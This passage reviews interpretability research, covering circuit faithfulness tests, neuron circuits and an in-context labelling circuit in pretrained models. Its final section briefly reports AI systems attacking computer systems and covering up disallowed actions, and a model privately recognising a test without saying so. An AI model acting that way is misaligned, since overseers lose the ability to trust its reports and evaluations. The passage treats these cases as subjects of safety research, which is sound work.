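The method could have missed real differences, so the researchers also trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different parts for the two rules. In these networks, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and overlap was 0.211 between rules, compared with 0.789 within a rule. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

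### How much the method decides

Makou and colleagues got very different scores for the same circuits depending on which edges they left intact. When they kept only the edges common to all conditions, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they kept every outgoing edge of any head or MLP that had at least one such edge, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. The difference reached 0.85 in one model. A list of heads can therefore look sufficient because unselected edges account for much of the accuracy.

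The ablation method also mattered. With resampling, band-specific edges helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029. This advantage nearly vanished with zero ablation, and Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to resampling. That explanation is uncertain because zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, with little accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than with resampling, though not statistically significant.

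Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of individual neurons. They studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of parts by estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. This circuit included a median of 88.6% of the parts selected for each example when the parts were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

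The stable circuits were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks that may be needed for almost anything. Li and Subramani also compared two methods of estimating importance. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for different tasks.

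In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons. In one experiment, setting a group to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect, and neither did replacing the group's values with those from questions about other capitals. The model needed the group's output, but the neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

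A second experiment used two-hop questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first hop alone, which often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions on which the full group changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that also did |
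|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model only slightly favored the right answer, since a small change was then enough to alter its answer. This is a pilot study, and values copied from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably. The study shows that more than one group of neurons can each be sufficient to change an answer.

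### Steps that outlast their places

The edges of the copying circuits in the Pythia models varied across the five conditions, but the two steps of induction recurred. In every model, previous-token heads were more common among the heads found in all five conditions than among the other heads. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the answer were found in all five conditions. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found in all five conditions gave lower accuracy than the full circuits, but using every edge found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of that gap.

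This is stronger evidence that the steps are stable than the competition between three induction heads, where the researchers had allowed no other solution. But it comes from only one trained copy of each model, so it shows that the steps are stable across inputs and extractions and doesn't show whether they are stable across retraining.

For the selective induction head, the number of layers limits where the steps can go. If comparing, pooling and choosing must happen in that order in separate layers, there is one way to arrange them in a three-layer network, four ways in a four-layer network and ten in a five-layer network. So the claim that the second layer pools the evidence may be true of every three-layer network that learns this solution but not of a deeper network that computes the same thing. The pooling heads within a layer can also swap roles without changing the output.

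Retraining could also change the steps themselves, as the different designs for two-hop reasoning suggest. To check this for the lag task, an experimenter could train many four-layer networks and apply the proposed exchange of pooled evidence to each layer in turn. If the pooling step survives retraining, the exchange should work at some layer in every network, though it may be the second layer in some and the third in others.

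## 2026: from small models to pretrained language models

Each network in the earlier sections learned one task from data made for that task. A pretrained language model learns from general text and has hundreds of attention heads as well as MLPs, so it may not handle a small task in separable stages. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) looked for such stages in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

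The task was to label sentences. Each prompt contained up to twelve examples, written as a sentence, an arrow and one of two labels, and ended with a new sentence and an arrow. For instance, "foo" might follow every pleasant sentence and "bar" every complaint. The labels are arbitrary, so a model can learn what they mean only from the prompt. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as likely.

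An ordinary induction head would not be enough, because it would match the final arrow to all the earlier arrows and split its attention between the two labels that followed them.

### Matching classes instead of tokens

The circuit Gao and Gao describe is the two-step induction circuit with a class in place of a token. In their account, about twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label token to the sentence before it and write that sentence's class at the label token, so the residual stream there holds both the label and its class. At the final arrow, other heads write the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to the label tokens whose class matches and copy their labels.

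The mechanism also includes a signal that opens the readout when a label has appeared more than once, and about two dozen heads, called the brakes, that lower the logit of the most recent label.

Gao and Gao tested the account by patching between prompts that differed in only one respect. Exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt lowered Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats, and patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of that drop. Patching both keys and values at those tokens in every layer reproduced the whole drop, but they point out that an untrained transformer would give the same result, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens.

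Replacing one example's sentence with one of the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. This effect came through the keys rather than the values. In the eight readers with the sharpest attention, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching the values raised it by 0.10. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference, so the readout depends on the class and not on the particular sentence.

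The later stages also work with a class signal that the model did not produce. None of the models learned to label words by parity, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote a class signal into the label tokens and the final position by hand, accuracy on the parity prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

They chose the readers and brakes on one set of prompts and ablated them on another, with random heads from the same layers as a control. The table gives the change in margin, in nats:

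| Heads ablated together | Qwen3-4B | Random heads | Llama-3.2-3B | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

The brakes offset a bias in the readers, which attend more to recent examples. Without the brakes, Qwen favours whichever label came last.

To test the connections between stages, Gao and Gao again changed the class of one example. With rare words such as "quil" as labels, this lowered Qwen's margin by 1.80 nats. Patching only the outputs of twenty reader heads lowered it by 1.08, so 60% of the effect passed through those heads. They then repeated the patch while holding the inputs to later layers at their original values. About 25% of the reader heads' effect went through attention heads in the last six layers, 39% through the MLPs in those layers, and 36% directly to the logits.

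The twenty readers carried the whole effect in SmolLM3 but only 45% of it in Llama. Holding Llama's later layers fixed did not reduce the effect. The lookup therefore appears in all three models, but the path from the readers to the answer is not the same in all of them.

### The signal that opens the readout

A head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to copy. The readers then attend mostly to the first position in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ label tokens match and have a score of $L$, the other label tokens have a score of 0, and the sink has a score of $S$. If $c$ stands for the contribution of all other positions, the attention on the matching labels is

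$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+c+e^{S}}.$$

When two of four labels match and $L=1$, $S=4$ and $c=0$, the sink gets 0.88 of the attention and the matching labels together get 0.09. If the sink's score falls by 3, the matching labels' share rises to 0.54.

Gao and Gao found a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow that has this effect. Adding it to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score, relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 in three readers. Adding random directions changed this relative score by at most 0.2.

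Sixteen heads in the first ten layers help produce the signal by detecting repeated labels, and heads in layers 20 to 23 average the result over the label tokens. As in the selective induction head, this average enters a later head's query, but here it determines whether the reader heads copy anything. What they copy depends on the match between classes.

Parts of this path are still unexplained. Ablating the sixteen detectors removed only about half of the difference between prompts with and without repeated labels. Removing the signal from the twenty readers' queries undid only a quarter to a third of its effect on the margin. The first link also held only partly in SmolLM3, where ablating the detectors shifted the signal slightly in the expected direction but raised the margin by 0.90 nats.

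The formula for $m$ also had mixed success. With constants fitted to each head on twelve-example prompts, its median error in predicting attention on prompts with one example per class was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. On eighteen-example prompts, the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, well above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set in advance. Each head gave the matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention, so extra matches split that total among more labels. In the hand-built circuits of the earlier sections, extra matches increase the total. Gao and Gao cannot yet explain why the heads in Qwen and Llama behave differently.

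### The circuit rebuilt in small networks

Gao and Gao then set the weights by hand for a three-layer attention-only network whose residual stream is much like that of a disentangled transformer.

| Layer | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Copy each sentence's class to its label token, and the new sentence's class to the final arrow; mark labels that appeared earlier |
| 2 | Average these marks at the final arrow |
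| 3 | Attend to the sink or to labels of the matching class, and copy the labels |

Only the repeat signal needs the middle layer. Without it, two layers would be enough for the lookup.

| Prompt | Intervention | Attention to the sink | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeated label | None | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| No repeated label | Add the repeat signal | close to 0 | 0.73 |
| Repeated labels | None | 0.02 | 0.83 |
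| Repeated labels | Ablate the detector | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Adding the signal back after ablating the detector restored the margin to 0.84, and removing the signal from the readers' queries lowered the margin to 0.39 again. The construction shows that these parts are enough to produce the behaviour. The construction also fits the formula for $m$ almost exactly, but only because the formula describes the softmax in its third layer.

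To find out whether training produces the same parts, Gao and Gao trained four-layer transformers with eight heads per layer, MLPs and 3.4 million parameters. Each "sentence" was three invented words that shared exactly one of eight hidden classes, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt. The networks learned the task abruptly and, as expected, stored classes at the label tokens. One or two heads in the last layer acted as readers.

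None of the first six networks developed the gate. In their training data, the examples always determined the right answer, whether or not a label repeated, so suppressing copying had no benefit. Gao and Gao then changed the data so that, when no label repeated, the right answer was a random label that did not appear in the examples, which made copying from them always wrong.

Four of five new networks learned this version. Their margins were 8.7 to 9.1 nats on prompts with repeated labels and 1.8 to 2.3 nats on the others. In all four, the residual stream at the final arrow distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an accuracy of 0.81 to 1.00 on new prompts. The accuracy in the first six networks was 0.45 to 0.62.

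The interventions were less consistent. Moving the residual stream along the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt could both open and close the readout in one network, only close it in a second, and only open it in a third. In the fourth, this had little more effect than moving the residual stream along a random direction.

The comparison still suggests that a gate forms when copying is sometimes harmful, although the networks differed in more than their training data. Three of the four trained for 80,000 steps, twice as long as the first six. The fourth trained for only 40,000 steps and the intervention had little effect on it, but its margins on the two kinds of prompt were about as far apart as in the other three. Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have a gate for a similar reason, since most text contains no labelled examples to copy from. Nobody has tested this by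 retraining a language model on text altered in this way.

### Ninety heads for one step

In the three-layer networks described earlier, one head could carry out a whole step, but in Qwen, ablating any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats.

Gao and Gao explain this by the weakness of any single head's output. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. But this limit applies only to direct contributions to the logits, and about two thirds of the readers' effect in Qwen went through later layers.

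Their own test did not support the explanation either. If the readers differed only in strength, amplifying a few should compensate for removing the rest. With rare-word labels, ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced this drop only to 0.46 nats, and stronger amplification made it worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information these three lack, and leave open why training spread the step over so many heads.

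Gao and Gao also tested whether the named heads were sufficient. They replaced every other head's output at the final arrow with its output on other prompts. By the earlier definition of faithfulness, a circuit of 79 heads scored 0.59 with symbol labels and 0.51 with rare words, while random sets of heads scored close to zero. Further searches added 110 heads, which raised both scores to about 2.3. They call the larger circuit complete, although it evidently omits many heads that reduce the margin.

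This result depended on the replacement values, as did the results for the circuits in GPT-2. Gao and Gao at first took these values from a prompt with the same sentences but different labels, and the 79-head circuit seemed to outperform the full model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels. With properly matched prompts, it did 0.28 nats worse than the full model.

The test also replaced only attention heads, and only at the final position. An attention-only account leaves out the contributions of the MLPs. Ablating the MLPs outside the last layers lowered the margin by 1.1 nats with symbol labels and by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food".

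### Other sizes and meaningful labels

A model may already associate the word "animal" with sentences about animals. To separate this association from what the model learns from the prompt, Gao and Gao tested each prompt with the natural labels and again with the two labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins is the part due to the examples, and half the difference is the part due to the label words' meanings.

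| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part that follows the examples (nats) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning (nats) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |

The counts for the two larger models come from a search over more than twice as many heads. Even the smallest model has readers, brakes and a working gate. Larger models follow exchanged labels better because the part that depends on the examples grows faster than the part that depends on meaning.

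Several predictions about the brakes failed. Gao and Gao expected their combined effect to grow steadily with model size, but it was smaller at 8B than at 4B. They also expected the brakes to become stronger after fine-tuning on prompts with many examples, where a bias towards the latest label reduces accuracy. Instead, the brakes stayed about the same, and the model came to depend on the readers about three times as much as before.

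The circuit did survive instruction tuning, a different kind of further training. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, the 189 heads identified in the original model were enough by themselves to keep 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples.

### Whether to keep tracing circuits

Gao and Gao's final circuit uses 189 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 attention heads to choose between two labels. Explaining everything a model does in similar detail would take an enormous amount of work. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms because this has proven difficult, and it now favours work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

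One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A tool that shows what a model represents at that moment can help even if nobody knows which heads produced the representation.

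One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of a language model turns an internal vector into a text description and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions may be misleading, and the researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a linear map to read concepts from the middle layers. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports a version that finds intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

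Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Readout tools can detect information in a layer, but they do not show whether later layers use it. A description of a label token might correctly identify the preceding sentence as a complaint, but patching was needed to show that this information affects the answer through the readers' keys. Knowing the circuit's parts also made it possible to find out why the gate exists, using a training experiment.

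New evidence also suggests that the parts of large models are easier to understand than researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running many of the experiments. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by testingthewaters (2026), adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on models whose architectures are secret.

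Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but most of them represented related concepts. If this holds widely, circuit analysis could extend to the MLPs, which Gao and Gao treated as whole blocks. But readable neurons alone would not explain how the neurons work together. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

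Studying individual neurons can also help with current safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This usually worked less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than keyword search. They also used neurons to study methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers alone could miss.
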